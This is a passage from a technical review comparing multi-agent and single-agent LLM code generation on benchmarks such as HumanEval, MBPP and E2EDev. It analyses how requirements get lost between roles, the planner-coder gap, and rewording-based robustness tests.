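| MetaGPT, HumanEval | 81.2% → 85.9% | 25% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 31% |
| Self-collaboration, MBPP | 52.2% → 68.2% | 33% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 6% |

Self-collaboration lost most of its benefit with the newer model, as Gao and colleagues argue. MetaGPT did not, and it still solved about five more of the 164 problems than Gemini alone, which is one of the better results for a staged team.

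It is unclear why MetaGPT did so well here and so badly in E2EDev's run of the same benchmark. Gao and colleagues followed the original papers' set-up, whereas Liu and colleagues deliberately did not adapt MetaGPT. If that explains the difference, a staged system must be carefully adapted to its task before its roles can help.

Gao and colleagues also compared the two approaches problem by problem. On about 80% of problems, both succeeded or both failed. When they switched from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, both approaches solved more problems, but the numbers solved only by the team and only by the single model hardly changed. The team's net advantage is the difference between those two numbers, so it should also have stayed about the same. This part of their evidence fits poorly with the claim that the advantage shrinks.

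In some of the cases that only the single model solved, the team had made the task harder for itself. In the self-collaboration system, an analyst and a tester raised so many unlikely inputs, such as a file name made only of spaces, that the coder lost track of the task.

On HumanEval, the teams used about five times as many input tokens and 3.5 times as many output tokens as the single model. Gao and colleagues did not give the single model the same token budget, so some of MetaGPT's remaining lead may come from additional attempts and repairs.

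### One agent playing every role

A multi-agent team divides work into steps and gives those steps to different agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) separates these two changes by having one agent carry out every step of multi-agent workflows in a single conversation. For each new role, the researchers added its instructions to the end of the conversation and called the same model again.

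If a staged team and a single agent use the same model and give it the same text at each step, they should produce the same distribution of answers. In practice, the single agent has more context because it keeps the whole conversation, while separate agents may receive only selected messages.

The workflows came from two programs, AFlow and OneFlow, that search automatically for a good sequence of steps. The table gives pass@1 with GPT-4o mini.

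| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| AFlow, separate agents | 90.1% | 78.8% |
| AFlow, one agent | 91.1% | 78.8% |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 91.6% | 81.1% |
| OneFlow, one agent | 92.1% | 81.4% |

On MBPP, the workflows scored six to nine points above direct prompting, so dividing the work into steps seems to have helped. The search programs tuned their workflows on a fifth of each benchmark's problems, while direct prompting had no tuning, which may exaggerate the gain. Using separate agents for the steps brought no benefit. This comparison is close to the control missing from MetaGPT's own experiments, although these workflows did not use MetaGPT's roles or documents.

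A single conversation can also be cheaper, because the model can reuse stored intermediate results when a call begins with text it has already read. The researchers estimated, assuming perfect reuse, that using one agent cut OneFlow's cost by 23% on HumanEval and 10% on MBPP, and AFlow's by 28% on MBPP but not at all on HumanEval. When they measured speed with a small open model, Qwen3 8B, the single agent was about as fast as the separate agents.

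Long projects may be different, because the conversation can exceed the amount of text the model can handle. The agent then has to summarise earlier work, and a summary can leave out a requirement just as a handoff can. HumanEval and MBPP problems are much too short to show how serious this would be.

The argument for using one agent also depends on every role running on the same model. A builder might choose a strong model for design and a cheap one for routine code. In a small trial, the researchers let AFlow combine GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mixed team scored 87.0% on HumanEval, lower than AFlow teams using either model alone, and 80.0% on MBPP, between the two. The researchers consider better-designed mixtures promising, but this one gave no reason to prefer a team.

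### Equal budgets on longer tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison. The researchers gave single agents and teams the same tools, task prompts and total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single agents could use tools and respond to the results, which makes them a much stronger baseline than direct prompting.

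Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers. The other three used a coordinator, a debate among equals, or both. The table shows how the average success rate changed relative to a single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best.

| Task | Worst team | Best team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
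| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at repairing software, but the losses were modest and the researchers tested each of the eight models on only 20 problems. If a single agent solves half of the problems, a relative loss of 2% is fewer than two of the 160 attempts. The 15% loss is harder to dismiss because, on the same assumption, it is 12 attempts.

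Financial analysis suits a team because agents can look into company filings, news and other sources at the same time, and a coordinator can combine their findings. With a coordinator, the average success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft, by contrast, making an object often took three actions in a fixed order. A team split this into separate jobs for looking up the recipe, checking the materials and making the object, although only the last job was necessary.

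Kim and colleagues did not test product manager or architect agents, so these results apply only indirectly to staged systems. But a MetaGPT-style team works through its stages one after another, so it has all the handoffs and little of the parallel searching that helped in finance.

They also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This could explain why teams help so little on easy programming benchmarks. The 45% threshold is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it accounted for only 37% of the variation in performance.

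Two systems that take the same number of steps can use different numbers of tokens, and counting tokens per agent can make a team look more efficient than it is. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of teams building web applications, found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that. But a builder pays for the whole team's tokens. If one agent working alone uses 100,000 tokens and each agent in a team of eight uses 40,000, the team uses fewer tokens per agent but 320,000 in total, so its bill is more than three times as high.

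## How requirements and file structure get lost between roles

A staged team can fail because one role changes or leaves out something that the next role needs. The most detailed evidence comes from E2EDev, the web-application benchmark on which MetaGPT met almost no requirements. Liu and colleagues had people examine a sample of 360 generated projects, and they found requirements that the product manager had shortened, exceptions missing from the plan and files that the engineer had not created. But direct prompting, which has no handoffs, also failed many requirements, so the division into roles explains only part of the problem.

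### Four types of failure

The sample has ten tasks, each attempted by six systems on six models. The annotators opened each program in a browser, tried out the required features and inspected the code. They sorted failures into four types.

| Failure type | What the annotator finds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code inconsistency | The interface looks complete, but the code behind it is missing, empty or broken | A button does nothing |
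| Missing requirement | Neither the interface nor the code contains the feature | The task requires a login, but there is no login form |
| Misaligned requirement | The feature exists but works differently from the specification | The user should delete an item by right-clicking, but has to press a separate button |
| Detail mismatch | The main function works but fails in unusual cases or gives the wrong feedback | A calculator accepts two operators in a row |

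The annotators agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The paper gives the number of expert annotators as four in one place and five in another, and its breakdown of projects among them adds up to 300, not 360.

The next table shows how many requirements of each type failed with two of the models, first GPT-4o-mini and then Qwen2.5-7B. The ten tasks seem to contain 54 requirements in total, because MetaGPT met none with either model and had 54 failures with each.

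| System | Code inconsistency | Missing | Misaligned | Detail mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 0, 12 | 3, 5 | 9, 20 | 22, 11 |
| GPT-Engineer | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 13, 21 | 18, 18 |
| Self-collaboration | 1, 12 | 0, 0 | 12, 21 | 20, 10 |
| MapCoder | 1, 44 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 26, 2 |
| ChatDev | 3, 12 | 0, 0 | 8, 15 | 24, 0 |
| MetaGPT | 36, 21 | 15, 33 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

GPT-4o-mini, prompted directly with the whole specification, still failed 34 of the 54 requirements. A builder can use this kind of result as a control. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) similarly measures what the model can do when one agent has all the relevant information. If that agent also fails a requirement, better handoffs alone may not fix it.

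One row of the table is doubtful. ChatDev has only 27 failures with Qwen2.5-7B, which would mean that it met half of the requirements in the ten tasks, but it met 11% in the automatic tests on all 46 projects. The ten tasks may have been unusually easy for it, or some failures may be missing from the count.

### The product manager shortens the request

Liu and colleagues found that MetaGPT's product manager repeatedly rewrote or compressed the original requirements. They think this partly explains why 25% of MetaGPT's failures were missing requirements and another 31% were incomplete or inconsistent implementations.

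The piano task shows why compressing requirements is harmful. The full requirement specifies a `tunes` folder for the sound files and an `active` class for the highlight, which the program must remove after 150 milliseconds. Suppose the product manager writes, "Clicking a key plays its note and highlights it briefly." This is a good summary for a person, but it omits the folder, the class name and the time limit. An engineer using it would have to guess all three, and a program that used `highlighted` would fail a test that checks for `active`.

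Compression probably matters less when the request is short. A Chinese tutorial on MetaGPT's product manager, *2.metagpt中的软件公司智能体 (ProductManager 角色)*, includes the log of a December 2024 run. The user asks for a snake game in a few words, and the product manager copies them exactly into the field for original requirements. E2EDev's descriptions run to hundreds of words, so a model has much more to shorten.

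Roles can also add requirements. Qian and colleagues describe an early ChatDev run whose task was to design a "basic" Gomoku game. In one step, the agents had to think of three ideas that would surprise the user, and they proposed visual themes, player avatars and special moves that players could unlock. Special moves would change the rules. Anyone comparing the result with the user's request should therefore look for additions as well as omissions.

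### The coder can't see the details

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* uses the term "observation model" for what an agent can see of the project and of the other agents' work. A staged system can produce a complete requirements analysis and still lose a feature if the coder's observation model excludes that analysis.

Liu and colleagues think ChatDev lost requirements between roles. One of its agents analyses the requirements, but the coder receives only high-level guidance from an executive role. They report that ChatDev and direct prompting had the worst omissions in tests with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Max, and point out that neither gives the coder direct access to a requirements analysis.

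The explanation is plausible but incomplete. ChatDev's coder had the same restricted view, yet ChatDev left out no requirements in the sample with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues report that ChatDev repeatedly places the original requirements at the start of its prompts. Its coder may therefore have had the user's full text but no list of separate tasks drawn from it. If so, the solution is to give the coder both the original request and the analysis.

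In the Gomoku run, a detail was lost at a handoff. While choosing a programming language, the agents settled on Python with Pygame, a library for making games, but recorded only "Python" for the next phase. The programmer then had to choose a library for the interface and used Tkinter. The agents later listed both libraries among the packages the user must install.

The user hadn't asked for Pygame, so losing it did little harm here. But a library that the user had specified could be lost in the same way. A builder can reduce the risk by recording the language and the libraries in separate fields.

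### A calculator exception disappears

Small constraints are easy to lose because each role concentrates on the main features. Liu and colleagues divide detail mismatches into unhandled edge cases, missing validation or error handling, and inconsistencies in what the interface displays. They attribute the last two mainly to requirements losing detail as they pass through several agents.

Their calculator example follows one edge case. The user requires each operator button to add its operator to the display. If someone enters several operators in a row, the calculator should keep only the last, so pressing 7, +, * and 3 should display `7*3`.

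In ChatDev, the coder received a list of components with a short description of each function. The description of `handleOperatorClick` was "appends clicked operator to the display". This works for a single operator but leaves out what should happen when the user clicks two in a row. A function written from that description would display `7+*3`, which is not a valid calculation. ChatDev's program failed the test for this case.

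MapCoder lost the exception in a different way. Before planning, it recalled three other projects (a to-do list, a weather app and a quiz), each with code and a plan. None dealt with consecutive operators. Its plan for the calculator then combined number and operator buttons in a single step that updates the display, and the resulting program also failed.

The self-collaboration system passed when it ran on GPT-4o. Its analyst had made the operator buttons a separate subproblem and mentioned "consecutive operator clicks" there. The part of the plan that the paper prints doesn't include the rule about keeping only the last operator, but the coder could read that rule in the original request. The plan probably helped by drawing the coder's attention to this case.

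This is only one case, however. Across the three models in the paper's main analysis, self-collaboration had the most detail mismatches and direct prompting had the fewest.

There is also some evidence that handoffs are not the main reason details get lost. Liu and colleagues calculated a softer score that gives credit for partly met requirements. With GPT-4o, switching from the strict score to the softer one raised direct prompting from 46% to 73% and ChatDev from 43% to 69%, a gap of about 27 points for both. If handoffs caused most of the losses, ChatDev's gap should have been noticeably larger.

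### The engineer ignores the planned files

Code inconsistency accounted for 44% of MetaGPT's failures. In over 43% of those cases, the engineer did not follow the architect's file structure, so this problem caused about 19% of all failures (0.44 × 0.43).

The files of a web application refer to one another by name. Suppose the architect plans `index.html` for the page and `script.js` for its behaviour. The engineer links the page to `script.js` but saves the code as `app.js`. The page opens normally and shows its buttons, but none of them work because the browser can't find the code.

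*The Specification Gap* (2026) describes a specification as a coordination contract between modules that different agents build independently. The architect's file list is part of such a contract, but in MetaGPT it reaches the engineer as text in a prompt, which a model can overlook. It is more reliable to have ordinary software create the planned files first and let the engineer write only to those paths. The engineer would then need a way to request a new file if the plan was incomplete.

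Following the architect's design is also not enough if the design is wrong, as with the misplaced files in Mieczkowski and colleagues' tests. A builder should check the design against the file paths in the request before checking the code against the design.

Code inconsistency also includes syntax errors. Of MetaGPT's syntax errors, 54% were malformed import statements or unmatched symbols, such as an unclosed bracket. Liu and colleagues suggest that the engineer had too much to do at once because it had to write code and operate tools in the same step. The tool instructions in its prompt outweighed the coding instructions by more than ten to one.

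They did not test this by shortening the tool instructions, so it remains a guess. The format could also be responsible, because quotation marks and line breaks may need special treatment when code is placed inside a tool call. A builder could test both explanations by having the model write plain code and ordinary software save it. If the syntax errors persist, the tools were probably not the cause.

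The mix of failures also depends on the model. In the sample, code inconsistency accounted for 67% of MetaGPT's failures with GPT-4o-mini but 39% with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, where missing requirements accounted for 61%. MetaGPT's overall percentages are therefore a poor guide to how it will fail with a particular model.

### Finding the loss by comparing documents

*Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (Cai et al., 2025) advises designers to check whether each handoff gives the receiving agent the information it needs. The table shows which documents to compare for each kind of loss.

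| Loss | Documents to compare | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortened request | User's request and PRD | A number, name or exception is missing from the PRD |
| Restricted view | Requirements analysis and the coder's full prompt | A requirement does not appear in the prompt |
| Faded exception | Each requirement and the description of the function that implements it | The description covers only the ordinary case |
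| Ignored file structure | Architect's file list and the finished folder | A planned file is missing, or the code refers to a file that does not exist |

The second comparison requires the exact text sent to the model, so the builder has to save the prompts as well as the documents. A diagram of which role receives which document is not enough, because the software may shorten or omit a document when it assembles the prompt.

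Numbering the requirements makes the comparisons faster. If the calculator's exception had its own number, such as 2b, a script could detect that 2b appears in the request but not in the component list. To catch changed wording under the same number in a PRD, the script can also look for exact values, such as 150 and `active` in the piano task.

The file comparison is the easiest to automate. In MetaGPT's colour-meter example, a script would report that `tests.py` is missing and `test.py` is unexpected. A difference can be harmless, such as when an engineer merges two files and corrects all the links between them. A reference to a file that does not exist is a much stronger sign of a broken program.

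A builder can find the handoff that needs fixing by looking for the first document where the detail is missing. ChatDev lost the calculator's exception before coding began, so a better coding prompt would have helped only if it restored the missing rule. If the detail reaches the coder's prompt and the program is still wrong, the coder has misread or ignored it.

### Fewer misaligned requirements

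In their main analysis, Liu and colleagues also found that multi-agent systems had significantly fewer misaligned requirements than direct prompting. They credit the step where an agent identifies the main components, such as the page layout and the JavaScript logic, before the coder starts. If the plan already connects a right-click to deleting an item, the coder is less likely to add a separate delete button.

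The benefit was uneven with the two smaller models. With GPT-4o-mini, MapCoder reduced misaligned requirements from nine to three, but ChatDev had eight and self-collaboration had 12. With Qwen2.5-7B, self-collaboration had 21, compared with 20 for direct prompting.

A low number of misaligned requirements can also be misleading, because a feature has to work before anyone can tell whether it works in the wrong way. MetaGPT had none with either model because nearly all of its features were missing or broken. MapCoder had none with Qwen2.5-7B, but 44 of its 46 failures with that model were code inconsistencies.

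MapCoder's result with GPT-4o-mini looks more like a real improvement. Detail mismatches rose from 22 to 26, but total failures fell from 34 to 30, so some features probably went from working wrongly to working with a small fault. That is useful if a person will repair the program, since adding a missing exception is usually easier than changing how a feature operates. Across all 46 projects, however, MapCoder met fewer requirements than direct prompting with the same model.

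### Repeating the original request

The simplest remedy is to give every role the user's original request along with the previous role's document. The engineer could then check the request for an exception missing from the design. Ordinary software should copy the request into the prompts, because a model may shorten it again. The MetaGPT version in the tutorial already saves the request in `requirement.txt`, which would make this easy.

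Liu and colleagues think that repeating the original requirements and earlier messages helped MapCoder and ChatDev preserve some details. But both missed the calculator's exception, and with GPT-4o-mini they had more detail mismatches than any of the other systems. The paper doesn't compare the same system with and without this repetition, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Including the task description in every turn would cost little for projects of this size. An average E2EDev description is no more than about 1,000 tokens long. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT averaged 10.46 turns and 20,501 input tokens per project, so repeating the description would add about 10,500 tokens, increasing input by about half. At $2.50 per million input tokens, that is less than three cents per project on top of the existing 9.5 cents. For a hundred-page specification, the cost would be far higher, and each role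 would need only the relevant parts.

Too much context can also make the code worse. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the code inconsistency in multi-agent systems to excessive or irrelevant context, such as the projects MapCoder recalls. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model. With Qwen2.5-7B, MapCoder had 44 code inconsistencies, compared with 12 for direct prompting. With GPT-4o-mini, MapCoder had only one.

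This is a good reason to remove unrelated examples, old conversation and unused tool instructions, but a weaker reason to avoid repeating the request, which is relevant by definition. Liu and colleagues found that code was more stable when the coder received only the requirements for its task and an analysis of the components. For the calculator's operator buttons, the coder would receive the user's exact requirement, the design of the display and the names of the files involved, but not the code for a weather app.

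The next agent must also be able to use the earlier work. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which studies coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, distinguishes handoff notes from ordinary summaries because their purpose is "operational rather than descriptive". A descriptive note might mention that the calculator has operator buttons, while an operational one would tell the coder which file to change so that pressing a second operator replaces the previous one.

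Repeating the user's request creates a new problem when the request conflicts with the design. If the architect follows a mistaken PRD and the engineer follows the request, the design and the code may not fit together. The prompts should therefore give the request priority and require each role to report a conflict instead of silently choosing which document to follow. The system also needs to send the report back to the role that wrote the faulty document.

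An option that uses fewer tokens is to give the full request only to the coder and a final checker. The system in *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (2026) starts from a formal requirements specification and can assess the finished code against it, repeating the assessment until no issues remain, up to ten times. This can catch a requirement that the plan left out, but only after the system has written the design and the code. Checking the PRD against the request first would often catch the omission before any code exists.

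## How a correct plan turns into wrong code

The coding role can implement a requirement incorrectly even when the plan includes it. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Enhancing Multi-Agent Systems for Robust Code Generation*, call this the planner-coder gap. They took problems that three multi-agent systems could solve and searched for new wordings that made the systems fail. In 113 of the 150 failures they examined by hand, the plan was logically sound but the code was wrong. However, they didn't run the same test on a single model, and other experiments show that single models also turn sound plans into wrong code.

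### Three steps from request to code

Lyu and colleagues reduce a staged system to a planner, which does the work before coding, and a coder. They write the process as three transformations:

R = requirements(r)

L = logic(R)

c = code(l₁) ∪ code(l₂) ∪ … ∪ code(lₘ)

Here r is the user's request, R is the set of requirements the planner finds in it, and L is a list of plain-language steps, l₁ to lₘ. The coder turns each step into a block of code, and the blocks make up the program c. Each transformation can lose different information.

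| Transformation | What can disappear | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request to requirements | A condition, a name or a sample result | The product manager shortens the request |
| Requirements to steps | The meaning of a term, or the correct result in an unusual case | "Handle the empty substring", with no value to return |
| Steps to code | A branch, or a rule that connects several steps | One step sorts a list and a later step needs the original order |

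The equations show where a loss can happen but not how large it is. They also fit some systems badly. In the third equation the coder works only from the steps, whereas the self-collaboration coder also receives the user's request. If that coder still writes the wrong program, the detail missing from the plan was in its prompt, and it either misread the request or followed the plan instead. Adding the request to the prompt is a sensible remedy for systems that leave it out, but it can't fix this error.

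### Searching for a wording that fails

Lyu and colleagues tested the systems by having GPT-4o reword programming problems without changing their meaning. It could rephrase a sentence, add one at the end of the description, split one into two, or condense two into one. A program that is correct for the old wording should also be correct for the new one. But PairCoder, one of the systems tested, wrote a correct function when asked to "return n-th Fibonacci number" and mishandled an edge case when asked to "give back" the same number.

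Software testers call this kind of search fuzzing. It starts with problems the system has already solved. In each round, the search picks a problem, rewords it in one of the four ways and runs the system on the new version ten times. If all ten programs fail, it records a failure and stops working on that branch. Otherwise it gives the new version a score:

score = (passes before − passes after) / 10 + average change in the plan

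The researchers measure the change in the plan by converting the old and new plans into numerical vectors and subtracting their similarity from 1. Suppose the system passed nine times out of ten with the original wording and six times with the new one, and the plans have an average similarity of 0.9. The score is the 0.3 drop in the pass rate plus the 0.1 change in the plan, or 0.4. Any version with a positive score goes back into the pool, where the search can reword it again.

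Including the plan in the score lets the search follow up a rewording that has changed the planner's approach but hasn't yet broken the code. But a model's plans vary from run to run even when the wording stays the same, so the plan part of the score will nearly always be above zero, and a harmless rewording can stay in the pool.

The researchers tested self-collaboration, MetaGPT and PairCoder, which generates several plans and selects one. They ran each system on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The problems came from HumanEval and MBPP (with the larger ET test sets), CodeContest (programming competitions) and CoderEval (real GitHub projects).

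### What the drops measure

The table shows pass@10 (at least one correct program in ten attempts) with GPT-4o before and after the search. The relative drop is in brackets.

| Dataset | Self-collaboration | MetaGPT | PairCoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 0.840 → 0.698 (17%) | 0.817 → 0.671 (18%) | 0.848 → 0.762 (10%) |
| MBPP | 0.691 → 0.576 (17%) | 0.698 → 0.609 (13%) | 0.738 → 0.679 (8%) |
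| CodeContest | 0.339 → 0.212 (38%) | 0.309 → 0.188 (39%) | 0.527 → 0.442 (16%) |
| CoderEval | 0.492 → 0.302 (39%) | 0.460 → 0.333 (28%) | 0.476 → 0.159 (67%) |

MetaGPT's HumanEval scores correspond to 134 solved problems before the search and 110 after it. The score fell by 14.6 percentage points, and the 24 lost problems are 17.9% of the original 134.

Across all the systems, models and datasets, the relative drops ranged from 7.9% to 83.3%. The largest was for MetaGPT with DeepSeek on CodeContest, where it had solved only 25 of 165 problems to begin with and kept four. (The paper's text names self-collaboration with GPT-3.5 as the worst case, but its table gives that combination a drop of 66.7%.)

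PairCoder held up best on three of the datasets, probably because it chooses among several plans. Lyu and colleagues attribute its collapse on CoderEval to the dataset's lack of public tests, which PairCoder uses to refine its code.

These figures don't measure how often an ordinary rewording will break a program. A problem counts as lost if the search finds one wording that fails ten times, however many other wordings worked. A user who phrases a request once is much less likely than the search to hit that wording. The average pass rate over randomly chosen rewordings would be a better guide.

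Chance can also produce some of these failures. Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, whatever the wording. The probability that at least one of w wordings fails all ten times is

1 − [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰]ʷ

With 15 wordings, this probability is about 1.5% for a problem the system solves half the time, but 35% for one it solves 30% of the time. Chance therefore probably explains some failures on problems the system could barely solve, but is unlikely to explain failures on problems it solves reliably. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when a test rewrites a code repository, one failed run on the changed version doesn't prove that the change caused the failure. Running each problem ten times helps, but Lyu and colleagues would also have needed to run the original wording as often as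 the search ran the new ones.

The search may also have been more thorough on the harder datasets. It was limited to 10,000 runs, enough to test 1,000 wordings ten times each. If that limit applied separately to each combination of system, model and dataset, MetaGPT with GPT-4o faced about three wordings for each of the roughly 300 MBPP problems it had solved, and about 20 for each of the 51 from CodeContest. Lyu and colleagues attribute the larger drops to longer and more complicated problem descriptions, and both explanations could be right.

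A few of the rewordings may have changed the problem. The researchers' manual check found that 99.2% kept the meaning, which is a good result for an automatic method. But that leaves eight in every 1,000 that didn't, and a search for failures is likely to select those. Changes in meaning can greatly reduce accuracy. In *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), GPT-4's score on HumanEval fell from 73.8% to 6.7% when the descriptions contained contradictions.

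### Failures with a sound plan

The search found over 700 failures. Two software developers agreed on categories in a pilot study, then sorted a random sample of 150 failures by cause. Their judgements matched closely (Cohen's kappa = 0.88). In 113 cases (75.3%), the plan was logically correct but the code was wrong. The plan was wrong in 23 cases (15.3%), and the remaining 14 (9.3%) were invalid because the original requirement was ambiguous.

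Lyu and colleagues divide the 113 planner-coder failures into five patterns.

| Pattern | Share of the 113 | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core concepts | 32.7% | The coder misunderstands a key term |
| Condition judgements | 22.1% | The coder leaves out one of the cases that need separate treatment |
| Edge cases | 19.5% | The plan mentions an unusual input but doesn't explain the expected result |
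| Complex logic | 15.9% | The coder can't follow a dense step, such as sorting each row's coordinates by column |
| Relational phrases | 9.7% | The coder misreads a quantity or position, such as "at least as much as" |

HumanEval-26 is an example of the first pattern. The task is to remove every value that appears more than once in a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a correct program removes both 2s and returns [1, 3, 4]. The planner wrote "remove all duplicates", which programmers often take to mean keeping one copy of each value. The coder read it that way, so its program would return [1, 2, 3, 4].

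HumanEval's own description avoids the problem because the task there is to remove all elements "that occur more than once", with this list as a sample. Either the rewording or the planner replaced that precise phrase with a vaguer one. The plan could have prevented the error with one more sentence saying to count how often each value appears and keep only those that appear once.

A condition in the problem can go missing from the code, as happened with a reworded version of HumanEval-128. The program has to add up the absolute values of the numbers in a list and multiply the total by the product of their signs, where the sign of zero is 0. The plan described the sum and the product of signs but didn't explain the rule for zero, and the coder left out the check. Code that treats zero as positive would return 3 for [3, 0] instead of 0.

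Both example plans are correct only if the reader already knows what they mean. Another researcher could reasonably classify them as incomplete and attribute the failures to the planner. The 75.3% is therefore not the rate at which coders incorrectly implement complete instructions. Many of these failures would probably disappear if the planner wrote more.

Newer coding agents still often write plans that lack detail. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' work before coding with checklists of what a good plan should contain. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to change the code, 64.5% of those about how to change it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. Codex and OpenCode showed the same decline. The coder needs the constraints to handle zero or an empty substring correctly.

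### The same mistakes without separate roles

A single model can make the HumanEval-26 mistake with no planner involved. *CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, 2026) reports a case in which a small Qwen3 model returned [1, 2, 3, 4] for the same list. With Reflexion, the model correctly wrote after a failed attempt that the code should remove all elements occurring more than once, but then submitted a program that kept the first copy of each.

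*CoMem*'s own method gives the model warnings about likely mistakes drawn from other tasks. The model then wrote a more specific note, to store each value's count in a dictionary and keep the values with a count of one, and the program that followed was correct. The two notes differ much as a vague plan differs from a detailed one.

In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the correct plan for each of 83 programming-contest problems. Each problem had a solution explanation written by the person who set or tested the problem. The table shows how many problems the models solved in one attempt.

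| Model | Problem only | With the model's own plan | With the expert's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

With both the full task and a correct plan in its prompt, the average model failed more than three fifths of the problems, and even GPT-5 failed about one in six. People wrote these plans for skilled programmers, so the plans may leave out details that a model needs, as a planner agent's steps do. But no separate planner agent caused those omissions, and plans the models wrote themselves gave no benefit on average.

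In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether passing a plan from one model to another does harm. They had different models write plans and code for 175 recent problems from LiveCodeBench and 217 from Code2Bench. The coding model always received the original task along with the plan. These are the LiveCodeBench results for three strong models.

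| Coder | No plan | Its own plan | Plan by GPT-5.6-Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | 66.9% |

In 27 of 44 pairings of different models across both benchmarks, the coder did at least as well with the other model's plan as with its own. Both DeepSeek models did much better with a plan by GPT-5.6-Sol. This suggests that the handoff itself didn't cause most of the damage, and that the quality of the plan made more difference than who wrote it. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' optional thinking modes, so a model that can reason at length before coding may gain less from another model's plan.

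For one contest problem, Qwen3-8B wrote a workable plan, which was to sort the numbers and count how many subsequences have each one as their smallest or largest element. It then failed to turn the plan into correct code. Ministral-3-8B-Instruct succeeded with the same plan, although it had failed with its own plan and without any plan. Qwen3-8B presumably didn't misread its own plan, so its error was in the implementation.

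Single models are also sensitive to the wording of a task. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) looked for the smallest change in a task description that makes a model's code incorrect, and found that models were less robust on more complex tasks. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that HumanEval scores collapsed almost completely after some word-level changes, but this was a cruder test, in which the changes split words in two and models copied the broken words into their code.

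The fragility that Lyu and colleagues found therefore can't be attributed to staging alone. Some of it probably comes from the underlying models, but their experiment can't show how much. They could measure this by running the same search on GPT-4o with direct prompting and allowing ten attempts at each wording.

*The Specification Gap* tested both a single agent and a team of two on 51 class-writing tasks, removing more and more of each description until only the methods' names and inputs remained. The average share of tests passed fell by about 33 points for both, from 89% to 56% for the single agent and from 58% to 25% for the team, whose agents each wrote half of the methods. The team did worse throughout, but the experiment had told one of its agents to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries, and had hidden the code that sets up their shared data. The similar drops suggest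 that a vague description hurts a single agent about as much as a team.

### Expanding the plan before coding

Lyu and colleagues' repair has two parts. The first is to reword the request. The system writes two alternative versions and splits its attempts equally among these and the original, so one unlucky phrase can't spoil every attempt.

The second part is a new agent, the monitor, which works between the planner and the coder and runs on the same model. Before coding starts, it expands the plan by explaining key terms and quantities, breaking large steps into smaller ones and working through three edge cases. After the coder finishes, the monitor compares the code with the expanded plan and can send the code back once. The monitor doesn't run the code, so it has the same weakness as any tester that only reads it.

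The monitor worked as intended on HumanEval-18, a problem about counting how often a substring occurs in a text. MetaGPT's plan included handling an empty substring but didn't specify how, and the coder handled that case incorrectly. The monitor added examples and a sequence of steps for it, and the coder then wrote a correct program.

The repair fixed between 40.0% and 88.9% of the failures from the search, depending on the system, model and dataset. The lowest rate was for PairCoder with DeepSeek on CodeContest (8 of 20), and the highest was for MetaGPT with DeepSeek on CoderEval (8 of 9). Across all combinations, the repair fixed 512 of 860 failures, or about 60%.

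The original systems would have solved some of these problems on new attempts without any repair. Lyu and colleagues treat those systems' success rate on these problems as zero because all ten attempts had failed. But if a system normally solves a problem 30% of the time, ten new attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one correct program. The natural control would have been to run the unrepaired systems again on the same wordings.

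The results for self-collaboration with GPT-3.5 hint at this. The repair fixed 83.9% of its planner-coder failures, but it also fixed 57.1% of the failures in which the plan was wrong, even though the monitor is meant to explain the plan, not correct it. The researchers suggest that explaining a faulty plan can expose the fault. Better wording or luck could also explain these fixes.

They also reran the whole search on the repaired systems, which is a fairer test because both versions go through the same process. This found 29–54% fewer failures in self-collaboration. The largest drop was 85.7%, from 14 failures to 2, for PairCoder with GPT-4o on HumanEval. The repair does seem to make these systems more robust, even if the first set of figures exaggerates how much.

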